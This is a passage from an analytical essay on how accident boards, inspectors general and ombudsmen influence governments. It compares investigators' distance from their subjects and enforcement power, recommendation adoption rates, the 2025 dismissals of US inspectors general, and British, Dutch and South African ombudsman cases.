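Investigators from different countries can also disagree when none of them has enforcement power. On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 dived into the Atlantic after leaving New York, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt delegated the investigation to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault in the aircraft's tail.

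Each side's conclusion suited its own country, since Egypt's government owned the airline and an American company had built the aircraft. The NTSB's case was stronger because it had tested the Egyptian theory by simulating the tail failures that might have caused the dive, and none matched the flight data.

The 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 157 people, divided investigators in a similar way. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the aircraft's automatic nose-down system in their final report of December 2022. The NTSB agreed that the system had pushed the nose down, but said that the Ethiopians had neglected the crew's performance. It also blamed a sensor's failure on a bird strike, rather than the electrical fault the Ethiopians had cited. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and the Ethiopian investigators worked under its transport ministry.

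The United States also had an interest in the outcome, because Boeing had built the aircraft and an American regulator had certified it. But France's investigators also thought that the report paid too little attention to the crew, even though France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The NTSB had itself criticised Boeing in September 2019 for its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond when the system activated.

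### Testing power against distance

An investigator's distance from the body it assesses seems to explain more of these cases than its lack of enforcement power does. Testing this requires a definition of distance that does not depend on how blunt the report is. Here, an investigator counts as close to the body it assesses if it is judging its own decisions, if the same minister, governor or government controls both, or if it depends on that body for future work. Independent agencies such as the NTSB, whose members a minister cannot direct, count as distant from the regulators they assess.

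| | Distant from the subject | Close to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish | MSHA on Massey: blunt. OSHA on BP: severe. West Virginia's regulator on Massey: restrained | MSHA on itself: frank about lapses, mild about their consequences |
| Could not punish | Chemical Safety Board on BP and OSHA: blunt. Cyber Safety Review Board on Microsoft: blunt. McAteer's panel on MSHA: blunt | ATSB on CASA in 2012: mild. ATSB on CASA in 2017: frank. Ethiopia on its airline: mild. McAteer's panel on West Virginia's regulator: blunt |

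Among investigators distant from their subject, those that could punish were mostly as hard on companies as those that could not. Among all the investigators that could not punish, only those close to their subject wrote mild reports. Distance therefore predicts bluntness better than enforcement power does, but three cases do not fit. West Virginia's regulator was restrained about a company it did not depend on, McAteer's panel criticised the administration that had appointed it, and the ATSB became franker about CASA without becoming more distant from it.

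A more general explanation would be that investigators soften their reports when bluntness could harm their own interests. McAteer's panel was to disband after reporting, so it had no future budget to protect. By 2017 another mild report would have harmed the ATSB more than a frank one. In West Virginia, Blankenship had spent more than $3 million of his own money on a judicial election, and a regulator there might reasonably have worried about offending him. But such motives are easy to find after the fact, and these explanations would need testing on cases chosen in advance.

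The cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because somebody wrote a harsh report or because somebody else exposed a mild one. The table omits cases where an investigator softened its findings and nobody noticed, and these are probably most common where no second body investigates.

Supporters of separation argue that a regulator that investigates accidents ends up judging its own decisions. To the extent that they are right, enforcement power still matters. An investigator without it avoids that conflict, but can be just as close to the regulator if the two share a minister or the investigator wants to stay on good terms.

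## What happens to the recommendations of accident boards

Both American accident boards address each recommendation to a named recipient and keep a public file on it until they close it, usually several years later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. These files make it much easier to study whether recipients adopt recommendations than whether investigators are candid, although the headline adoption rates can mislead.

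### From recommendation to closure

Recipients of the recommendations include regulators, state governments, manufacturers, unions and trade associations. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also sends recommendations to the organisations that draft voluntary industry codes.

Only government recipients face a legal deadline for replying. The Department of Transportation has 90 days, and the EPA and the Department of Labor have 180. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a Secretary of Transportation who accepts a recommendation must also send a timetable for carrying it out. Each year the Secretary must tell Congress which airline recommendations the department has refused or not yet finished.

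These deadlines have little force. In September 2002 the CSB called for tighter regulation of chemicals that can react violently. OSHA and the EPA both missed the 180-day deadline, and EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) reported that neither agency was likely to face a penalty.

The CSB can mark a recommendation as unacceptable if any recipient, including a company, has not replied within 270 days, as happened with Yenkin-Majestic. The table simplifies the definitions in the Chemical Safety Board's *What are CSB recommendations?*

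| Class | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response | The recipient has not sent a substantive reply, or the board has not finished assessing it |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board wants and has sent a timetable |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or has not replied, but the board thinks persuasion might still work |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked, something equivalent, or more |
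| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has refused or not replied, and the board has given up on persuasion |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for example because the plant has shut |
| Closed, reconsidered or superseded | The board accepts the recipient's objection or has issued a newer recommendation |

The NTSB's classes work the same way. At both boards, a refused recommendation stays open as long as the board hopes to change the recipient's mind, and while it is open it does not lower any rate based on closed recommendations.

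### How many recommendations people adopt

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The rate has hardly changed in years. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported a rate of almost 82 per cent when the board had issued 12,100 recommendations.

In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives different counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate of 88 per cent. The annual report gives separate figures for the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for all other recipients.

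| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transport agencies | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Everybody else, including companies, states and trade associations | 77 | 5 | Not given |

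The transport agencies and the Coast Guard adopted 84 per cent of the recommendations that the board closed, while other recipients adopted 94 per cent. The agencies adopted a smaller share even though the law requires the Secretary to reply. But the board asks more of regulators, which may have to write a rule for a whole industry. By contrast, after a seaplane crash near Seattle killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, satisfied three recommendations by revising its maintenance manual and sending a notice to operators. Companies may also comply because a regulator can punish them or a victim's family can sue, so their high rate does not show what the board could achieve without anyone else's enforcement power.

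If the board had closed all 197 refusals in the last column as unacceptable in 2025, these agencies' rate for the year would have fallen from 84 to 15 per cent, but the NTSB's all-time rate would have fallen only from 82 to about 81 per cent.

In August 2026 the Chemical Safety Board's *RSS Feeds* page showed that the board had closed 927 of its 1,054 recommendations, or 88 per cent. But the board also closes recommendations that recipients have refused. According to its *Recommendations Statistics* for January 2017, the board had by then issued 788 recommendations and closed 599 of them. Recipients had adopted 523 and refused or ignored 23, and the other 53 no longer applied or the board had reconsidered or replaced them. Recipients had therefore adopted 66 per cent of all the recommendations issued and 87 per cent of those closed.

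| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, out of all issued | 599 / 788 | 76% |
| Adopted, out of all issued | 523 / 788 | 66% |
| Adopted, out of all closed | 523 / 599 | 87% |
| Adopted, out of those adopted, refused or ignored | 523 / 546 | 96% |

If recipients had adopted the same share of closed recommendations by 2026, they would have adopted about 77 per cent of all the recommendations the board had issued.

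Recipients may also stop doing what they agreed to do. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007) urged the CSB to check for this, and the board's rules now require periodic surveys of major closed recommendations.

A board can also raise its closure rate by issuing fewer recommendations. In the 2025 fiscal year, the CSB issued 25 recommendations and closed 51. Its director of recommendations, Chuck Barbee, said the staff were always happy when this happened because "our numbers get better", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. He added that each closure meant somebody had closed a safety gap. But a higher rate does not by itself show that recipients have become more willing to act.

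### What a high rate can hide

Suppose a board issues 100 recommendations. Ninety are cheap, such as rewriting a manual, and each would prevent one death over the next 20 years. Ten are expensive, such as fitting new equipment to every aircraft, and each would prevent 20 deaths. Recipients adopt 80 of the cheap ones and two of the expensive ones. The uptake rate is 82 per cent, the same as the NTSB's, but the adopted recommendations prevent only 120 of the 290 avoidable deaths, or 41 per cent. Adopting all ten expensive recommendations and only 40 cheap ones would lower the uptake rate to 50 per cent but prevent 240 deaths.

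Refusing a costly recommendation can still be reasonable. If one of the ten cost $1 billion, preventing each death would cost $50 million, nearly four times the roughly $13 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life saved. The NTSB's *Status Definitions* state that the board does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues in *Up in the Air* that any rule the agency proposes needs a cost-benefit analysis and goes to the White House budget office. The journalists examined NTSB recommendations made to the FAA since 2000 and found that the board had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with newer ones after another crash. In letters about recommendations on which the NTSB considered the FAA's response unacceptable, they found the word "cost"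 in 90 cases. The FAA told them that it agrees with the vast majority of the board's recommendations, which is consistent with their findings.

Cost doesn't explain every refusal. In 2025 the NTSB closed six recommendations to the FAA after finding the agency's response unacceptable. In three of them, the NTSB had asked only for new guidance or a message to the FAA's own staff. In one of these, it asked the FAA to tell inspectors about a particular accident and remind them how to watch airlines that are merging or losing many employees. The FAA had already mentioned the accident in a daily broadcast to staff and considered that enough, but the NTSB pointed out that the broadcast had not included the reminder.

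### Combustible dust

Sugar, flour, wood and many metals can explode when suspended in the air as fine dust. In November 2006 the CSB published a study of 281 dust fires and explosions that had killed 119 American workers since 1980, and asked OSHA to write a standard for industry in general. OSHA had regulated dust in grain elevators since 1987, and deaths there had fallen.

Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The House of Representatives passed a bill ordering OSHA to write the standard, but the Senate did not. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009. In July 2013 the CSB voted unanimously to label OSHA's response unacceptable and made a dust standard the first of its "most wanted" improvements, as Morrison reported from the meeting in *Recap*. OSHA dropped the rule from its agenda in 2017 under the Trump administration,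 but the Obama administration had already let it stall, so hostility to regulation is only part of the explanation. A standard covering everything from bakeries to metal recyclers is also hard to write, and OSHA can already cite employers for dust under more general rules.

Some companies were no more responsive. A metal dust explosion at AL Solutions in West Virginia killed three workers in 2010, and in October 2020 the Chemical Safety Board closed all four of its recommendations to the company as refused or unanswered. Didion Milling, whose corn mill in Wisconsin exploded in 2017 and killed five people, did not answer the board's recommendations until the board publicly rebuked it in 2025. The board has since closed two of them. Public criticism had at least a little effect on Didion, but in 20 years it has not led OSHA to issue a standard.

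### Automatic train control

In August 1969 two passenger trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB investigated and in 1970 recommended work on a system, now called positive train control, that would stop a train automatically if its driver missed a signal. The board repeated its request over the years, but the rail regulator, the FRA, kept declining to require the system, largely because of its cost.

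On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal while exchanging text messages. His train hit a freight train, and 25 people died. A law signed five weeks later required railways to install positive train control by 2015. The system automatically brakes a train when the driver fails to. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railways finished in December 2020, half a century after the National Transportation Safety Board first recommended such a system.

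The FRA had grounds for its reluctance. When it wrote the rule that Congress had ordered, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The NTSB counts about 300 deaths since 1969 in accidents that the system could have prevented, or roughly six a year. Valued at $13 million each, six deaths come to about $80 million a year, while the railways spent more than $10 billion on installation. Counting injuries and damage would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Whether the FRA neglected the recommendation or judged it correctly depends on how much society should pay to prevent rare accidents that kill many people at once. Cost-benefit analysis usually gives deaths in such accidents no extra weight, but Congress appears to have given them a lot.

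The FRA's record on other recommendations is harder to defend on grounds of cost. A journalism centre examined 81 NTSB recommendations to the agency and found that it had acted on five, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The others were probably not all as expensive as train control.

### Aircraft location receivers

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Since 2020 the FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position, but not to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts and warns the crew. The NTSB had long argued for receivers. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, in the NTSB's simulations, a receiver could have alerted the jet's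 crew 59 seconds before the collision.

How quickly the government acted depended on what the board asked for. In March 2025 the board issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route that ran beneath the approach to one runway. Changing the route required no new equipment, and the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. The board's final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations, including one to require receivers and cockpit alerts on civil and military aircraft.

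The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The NTSB had opposed the first version of the House bill, which fell short of what the board wanted on receivers and some other points. Lawmakers left for their August recess without agreeing on a final text. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps behind the collision. She wanted a vote in September.

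In all three cases, a regulator had the power to make the rule the board wanted and did not use it. The power to fine companies would not have helped the boards, because there was no rule for the companies to break. If the boards could write the rules themselves, they would probably have to produce the same cost-benefit analyses that stopped the regulators, unless Congress exempted them. Congress overcame this obstacle for train control by ordering the regulator to act, but only after a crash that killed many people.

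### The proposal to abolish the Chemical Safety Board

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for only enough money to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal* quotes the administration's complaints that the board duplicated "substantial capabilities" at the EPA and OSHA, produced "unprompted studies" of the chemical industry, and recommended policies that it had "no authority to create or enforce". The administration argued that the work belonged in agencies that could issue regulations. This is the strongest form of the case against investigators without enforcement power, because it treats their lack of power as a reason to abolish them.

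The claim of overlap is partly right. OSHA and the CSB both investigated the explosions in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and Congress foresaw the problem in 1990, when it told the CSB to sign an agreement with OSHA to limit duplication. But OSHA investigates whether an employer broke its rules, and it has little reason to ask whether the rules or its own inspections were adequate. The CSB examined both after the Texas City refinery explosion. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, called the administration's justification "a lie", according to Truthout's *Trump Shutters Federal Agency That Investigates Industrial Chemical Explosions*. People in the chemical industry also opposed the closure, as Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* reported.

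The board did not close, despite Truthout's headline. In January 2026 Congress gave it $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as the year before. In April the administration tried again to close it in its budget request. By then Congress had refused to cut the board in five appropriations bills across President Trump's two terms, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets*. The same request would cut nearly 7.5 per cent from the budget of OSHA, one of the two agencies that would supposedly take over the board's work.

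On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, collapsed and killed 11 workers. The tank could hold 900,000 gallons and was about 90 per cent full, according to *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026). The disaster made the question of who would investigate such accidents without the Chemical Safety Board more pressing, though it does not show that the board prevents them, since the board existed at the time. Without the board, the state's workplace regulator could look for violations, but no independent federal agency would have the job of finding out whether better rules could have prevented the collapse.

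Three things could explain the effort to abolish the board: its management, its bluntness, or the administration's wider budget policy.

The Chemical Safety Board has had management problems. Congress's auditors reported serious shortcomings in 2008, and its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned in 2015 after lawmakers criticised how he ran it. Staff shortages and infighting later slowed its work, and it had 14 unfinished investigations by 2021. But according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), the board cleared its backlog in December 2023, about 17 months before the administration proposed closing it in May 2025. The administration's stated reasons for the proposal do not include mismanagement.

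The board's history does not fit well with the explanation that the administration disliked what it published, which the complaint about "unprompted studies" suggests. *Decline in CSB Report Recommendations* (2018), by PEER, a group that represents public employees, compared the investigations completed under Moure-Eraso with those that his successor, Vanessa Sutherland, both began and completed. Moure-Eraso's 12 cases produced 101 recommendations, about 24 of them for new or stronger regulation. Sutherland's six produced 17, none of them for regulation. One large case, a fire at a Chevron refinery, accounts for more than half of the 24, so the contrast is less sharp than the totals suggest. Still, the board asked for less under Sutherland, and the administration tried to abolish it every year from 2017. The Obama administration never tried to abolish the board, even though the board publicly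 rebuked it over dust. The White House has not proposed closing the NTSB, which is at least as blunt and also has no enforcement power, although the president dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Budget policy is a better explanation. The 2025 request covered several small independent agencies at once and referred to redefining "the proper role of the Federal Government". Saving money cannot have been the main aim, because $14 million is about two millionths of federal spending. A general preference for fewer independent agencies would explain why the proposal came back every year whatever the board did. Dislike of the board's recommendations may still have helped put it on the list.

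Enforcement power would not have given the board much protection, because the administration also sought cuts at OSHA, which issues fines. The board's lack of that power may still have made it easier to target, since no company would lose a licence or escape a fine if the board closed. Congress's control of the budget has protected the board so far.

The president could still stop the board's reports by nominating no new members, even if Congress kept paying for its staff. Only two of the board's five seats are filled, and both members' five-year terms end in early 2027. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, summarised a warning from the inspector general who oversees the board that if one member left, the other could approve a budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations.

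## Inspectors general and ombudsmen

A president can silence an inspector general by dismissing them, which is faster than silencing the Chemical Safety Board. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general in one evening. Their offices kept all their legal powers, so the reports those offices have published since help to show how much candour depends on job security. South Africa's ombudsman, by contrast, gained power in 2016, when the country's highest court made its remedies binding.

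### Auditors who run nothing

The modern inspector general grew out of a House committee's 1976 investigation of waste at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee found the department's own auditors weak and proposed putting them under one official with "no program operating responsibilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes how Congress extended that model to 12 agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Act forbids agency heads from giving inspectors general programmes to run. The Senate committee behind it saw an inherent conflict of interest when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. Congress had used similar reasoning in 1974, when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

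Fraud prevention now makes this rule harder to follow. Since the pandemic, Congress and two administrations have wanted inspectors general to help stop fraud before the money goes out, and a White House task force set up in March 2026 includes some of them. The Congressional Research Service points out that they may then have to audit controls they helped design.

Inspectors general are a poor test of whether people talk more freely to investigators who cannot punish, because some of their agents carry guns and make arrests, and their findings often lead to punishment by others. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, from the council of all federal inspectors general, credits their investigations with 3,957 successful prosecutions and 3,091 personnel actions, such as reprimands and firings, in fiscal year 2025. Their hotlines still handled 825,027 complaints that year, but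 most callers are presumably reporting somebody else, so the total is weak evidence of how many would admit their own mistakes.

The Act is meant to protect inspectors general by having them report to both the agency head and Congress. Twice a year, each inspector general gives the agency head a summary of the office's work, including recommendations the agency has not carried out. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the deadline is seven days. Inspectors general must also post their audit reports online within three days of sending the final version to the agency.

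The president's budget must also show what the inspector general originally asked for, and the inspector general can tell Congress if the proposed amount would substantially inhibit the office's work. So a hostile agency head can still resist an inspector general, but has trouble doing so in secret. These protections depend on members of Congress acting on what they learn.

### Recommendations that stay open

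An agency must issue a formal decision on each audit finding, a stronger duty to respond than any company owes an accident board. Even so, more than 12,000 recommendations from inspectors general are open across the federal government, and about 2,000 of them are over five years old.

In September 2026, the *Recommendations Tracker* of the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG) listed 3,529 recommendations that the department had implemented and 1,051 that it had not. That is an uptake rate of 77 per cent, a little below the NTSB's 82 per cent, though the NTSB's figure leaves out recommendations that are still open.

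The inspector general's office at the Social Security Administration re-examined recommendations that the agency had marked as finished. SSA OIG (2026) listed 183 unimplemented recommendations worth about $4.9 billion in potential savings and programme improvements. The agency had reported 89 of them, nearly half, as closed, which is a reason to distrust uptake figures that nobody has checked.

Some larger published figures measure other things. CIGIE puts the potential savings from inspectors general's work in 2025 at $65.6 billion, or about $17 for every dollar spent on them. Of this, $45 billion would come from agencies acting on the year's audit recommendations. The other $20.6 billion is money that courts ordered people to pay or that they repaid voluntarily, about $5 for each dollar spent. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, estimates that its own open recommendations, which are separate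 from the inspectors general's, could save between $132 billion and $251 billion.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office fired inspectors general across the government in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, while press reports usually give 17.

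The law lets a president remove an inspector general for any reason, but the president must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale". Congress tightened this requirement in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term. In 2025 he removed more without giving either. He told reporters that he did not know them, but that some people thought some were unfair or not doing their jobs.

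Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains that she refused because Trump could send Congress the proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not an irreparable harm that justified an injunction. Government Executive (2025) reported that she would wait for the Supreme Court to rule on Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission before deciding whether the government owed them back pay.

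The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled for Trump in that case in June, holding that the president must have the power to remove his "subordinates" (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). The same paper reports that a district court has since upheld protections for some lower-ranking officers, so the ruling may not reach everybody. But the ruling does make it riskier for Congress to limit the grounds for dismissing an inspector general. In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides in the inspectors general's case to prepare for summary judgment, with the question of back pay still open.

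The notice rule could have given the inspectors general about another month in office. Its main purpose was to let Congress object before a dismissal took effect, which Congress could not do once the agencies had locked the inspectors general out. Two senators asked the White House for the missing notice and reasons but, according to the judge, got no reply.

### What the offices have published since

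*Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the Cabinet departments' inspector general offices issued on average 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in 2020–2024. By May 2026 the average office had lost 19 per cent of its staff. The report is by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that has criticised the administration's treatment of the civil service.

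The fall in audits is therefore about what one would expect from smaller offices, even if their staff had not become more timid, but the fall in investigations is harder to explain by staffing alone.

| Department | Fall in the inspector general's staff | Fall in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 31% | 55% |
| Education | 28% | 54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 25% | 59% |

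Reports fell about twice as much as staff in all three. The Partnership for Public Service suggests an innocent explanation, that shrinking offices drop investigations first because they are mostly discretionary. Two government shutdowns also interrupted the work.

The contents of the reports are better evidence of candour than their number. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* draws on draft reports and interviews with current and former staff, most of them anonymous. Cheryl Mason, Trump's choice for inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. The drafts show she removed whole sections on how the loss of primary care doctors had affected the department's health system. She also ended the office's early public warnings about urgent problems, which the secretary's staff had found distracting. Mason told the reporters that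 the deleted material was outside the scope of the report and that the warnings achieved little. She said she passes on the secretary's concerns but makes the final decisions herself.

Mason's explanation of the cuts may be sincere. Still, the published report left out something her investigators thought readers should know, and a former adviser to the secretary made that decision. Trump dismissed Paul Martin as inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID a day after Martin published a warning about the effects of dismantling it. Martin said that many offices now practise self-censorship.

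Some inspectors general remained candid. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whom Trump had kept, reported that the department had delayed or refused more than 20 requests for information in six months. The Education Department's inspector general published a section on what the department had withheld, and later reported that the department would not supply an organisation chart. Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records, but the Act does not let them subpoena federal agencies, so they depend on the agency head, and ultimately the president, to enforce that right.

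The administration has also targeted the inspectors general's funding. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from their council, CIGIE, for more than a month. The council hosts many of their websites, so reports and online complaint forms went offline. Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports a proposal to give the Cabinet departments' offices an average of 12 per cent less than in 2024. Congress has so far declined to cut their budgets on average, much as it has refused to close the Chemical Safety Board, but it has done less to protect their jobs.

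Because the statute stayed the same, the decline is good evidence for the protections view. The administration also chose new leaders with political ties and cut staff, which could have contributed to the decline. But people without security of office are exposed to such changes, so it would be odd to treat these as wholly separate causes.

### Acting and confirmed inspectors general

When an inspector general's post is vacant, an acting inspector general runs the office, often for years. One theory is that acting heads write softer reports because they may want the permanent job, which the president or agency head fills.

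In 2018, GAO surveyed inspectors general and their staff about whether offices are less independent under acting heads. According to the Congressional Research Service, some respondents, including permanent inspectors general, saw no loss of independence. They reasoned that acting heads have the same powers, follow the same standards and are usually career auditors. But in 2016 the inspectors general's council had told Senate leaders that people would inevitably see a permanent inspector general as more independent. The survey collected opinions, mostly from people with a stake in the answer. A better study would compare the reports that one office published under an acting head with those it published under a confirmed one.

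Events since 2025 do not fit the theory well. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, complained to the secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays", and the administration replaced her shortly afterwards. Mason had the Senate's approval when she cut the sections on doctors. Confirmation seems to offer little protection when the president chooses the candidate and a friendly Senate approves. But acting heads are easy to replace, as Rocque found, and her successors probably know that.

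### How ombudsmen get remedies

An inspector general usually chooses what to audit, whereas an ombudsman mostly waits for a complaint. In Britain, a person who thinks a government department has treated them badly asks a member of Parliament to refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The investigators work in private and can demand documents and testimony much as a High Court judge can. They ask whether the department committed maladministration, meaning that it handled the matter badly, and whether this caused the person an injustice. If they find both, the ombudsman recommends an apology, a payment or a change of procedure.

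Public bodies usually comply with ombudsmen's recommendations. English councils had reached a compliance rate of over 99 per cent by 2008 and have maintained it. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has had less success. Her office put compliance with its proposals at about 90 per cent for 2014 and under 80 per cent for 2018. The English and European rates are not directly comparable, because the European figure includes general suggestions for better administration as well as remedies for individuals. Both rates also count every case equally, so repaying a family's care fees would count the same as compensating millions of pensioners.

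In *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control* (2001), the Dutch legal scholar Marc Hertogh compared the influence of Dutch administrative courts, whose rulings are binding, with that of the National Ombudsman, whose reports are not. Using case studies of how public bodies changed their policies in response to each, he found that the ombudsman had more influence. He attributed this to their different styles of control. A court rules on whether one past decision was lawful, so officials can obey the ruling without changing their general practice. The ombudsman discusses a problem with the agency and suggests improvements, and officials are more willing to learn from someone who isn't giving them orders.

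Hertogh's result contradicts the simplest argument for giving investigators more power, but it rests on a few case studies from one country, the Netherlands, where officials are used to settling disputes by negotiation. Dutch law also generally keeps the ombudsman out of matters that an administrative court can decide, so the courts get the disputes over rights and money while the ombudsman gets more complaints about delay and rudeness, which are easier to fix. Hertogh measured changes in policy, but a person who is owed money may care more about an enforceable judgment.

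The later Dutch childcare benefits scandal tested both institutions. The tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on a group of more than 200 families and recommended apologies and compensation, but the authority did not compensate them. The country's highest administrative court could have stopped the practice at any time, but it kept upholding the authority's harsh reading of the law until October 2019, two years after the ombudsman's candid report. Compensation came after journalists and members of parliament had exposed the affair, which brought down the government in January 2021.

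### The women's state pension

British law requires ministers to take an ombudsman's findings seriously but does not require them to pay compensation. The leading case began in 2006, when the Parliamentary Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, reported that official leaflets had misled people about how safe their company pensions were. Many had lost most of their pensions when their employers went bankrupt. The government rejected the finding, and some pension scheme members, including Henry Bradley, went to court.

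In *Bradley* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that the ombudsman's finding did not bind the minister, but that he needed cogent reasons to reject it because it followed a full investigation. Preferring his own view was not enough, even if that view was reasonable. The court ruled that his rejection of the finding on the leaflets was unlawful. By then ministers, under political pressure, had already promised a more generous assistance scheme.

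Under this test, ministers therefore have something close to a duty to respond to an ombudsman's findings of fact and fault, and courts can enforce it. They have more freedom to refuse a recommendation, and the most expensive dispute of recent years was about that difference.

In 1995 Parliament decided to raise women's state pension age from 60 to 65, the same as men's, in steps starting in 2010. A 2011 law sped up the change. Many women born in the 1950s said they had learned of it too late to save more or work longer. In 2021 the ombudsman found maladministration because the Department for Work and Pensions had started writing to the women individually 28 months later than it should have. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended payments of between £1,000 and £2,950 each, which would total between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion. The ombudsman expected the department to refuse, so it took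 the unusual step of asking Parliament to intervene.

In December 2024 Liz Kendall, the Work and Pensions Secretary, accepted that there had been maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay compensation. She argued that earlier letters would have made little difference, because few people remember unsolicited letters and because surveys showed that about 90 per cent of women of the relevant age knew by 2006 that the pension age was rising. The ombudsman had relied on a 2004 survey in which only 43 per cent of the affected women knew their own pension age. Both figures could be right, because a woman could know that the age was rising without knowing that she would have to wait until 65.

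The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality took the government to court. In November 2025, a few weeks before the hearing, Kendall's successor, Pat McFadden, said he would retake the decision. Officials had found a 2007 evaluation of the department's pension forecast letters that nobody had shown to Kendall. The campaigners dropped their case. In January 2026 McFadden repeated the apology and again refused compensation, saying the older evidence supported the view that most of the women would not have read and remembered a letter.

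The litigation won the women a second decision and uncovered a forgotten document, but they received no money. The case also departed from the pattern Thompson had found, in which every completed case the ombudsman reported to Parliament ended in a remedy. Those remedies had cost much less, except for the compensation over the failed insurer Equitable Life. In that case the government paid about £1.5 billion towards losses it estimated at more than £4 billion.

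Supporters of stronger powers can fairly say that an apology without payment does not remedy the injustice. But a binding power would have let an appointed official commit up to £10.5 billion of public money, and Parliament would probably not grant such a power. If it had, an ombudsman who knew that the Treasury had to pay might well have recommended less, as Kirkham's argument about boldness implies.

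### South Africa makes the remedies binding

South Africa's constitution empowers its ombudsman, the Public Protector, to investigate misconduct in government and "take appropriate remedial action". For years it was unclear whether this action was binding. In 2014 a High Court judge, borrowing from *Bradley*, held that it was not, but that officials needed rational grounds to reject it. An appeal court disagreed the next year. On 31 March 2016 the Constitutional Court settled the question, holding that remedial action binds the people it addresses unless a court sets it aside.

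The dispute that reached the Constitutional Court concerned President Jacob Zuma's home at Nkandla. In 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported that the state had paid for a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and an amphitheatre there in the name of security, and that Zuma should repay part of the cost. He did not, despite two years of publicity, and the National Assembly, in which his party had a majority, excused him. The court then ordered him to pay, and within six months he repaid about 7.8 million rand.

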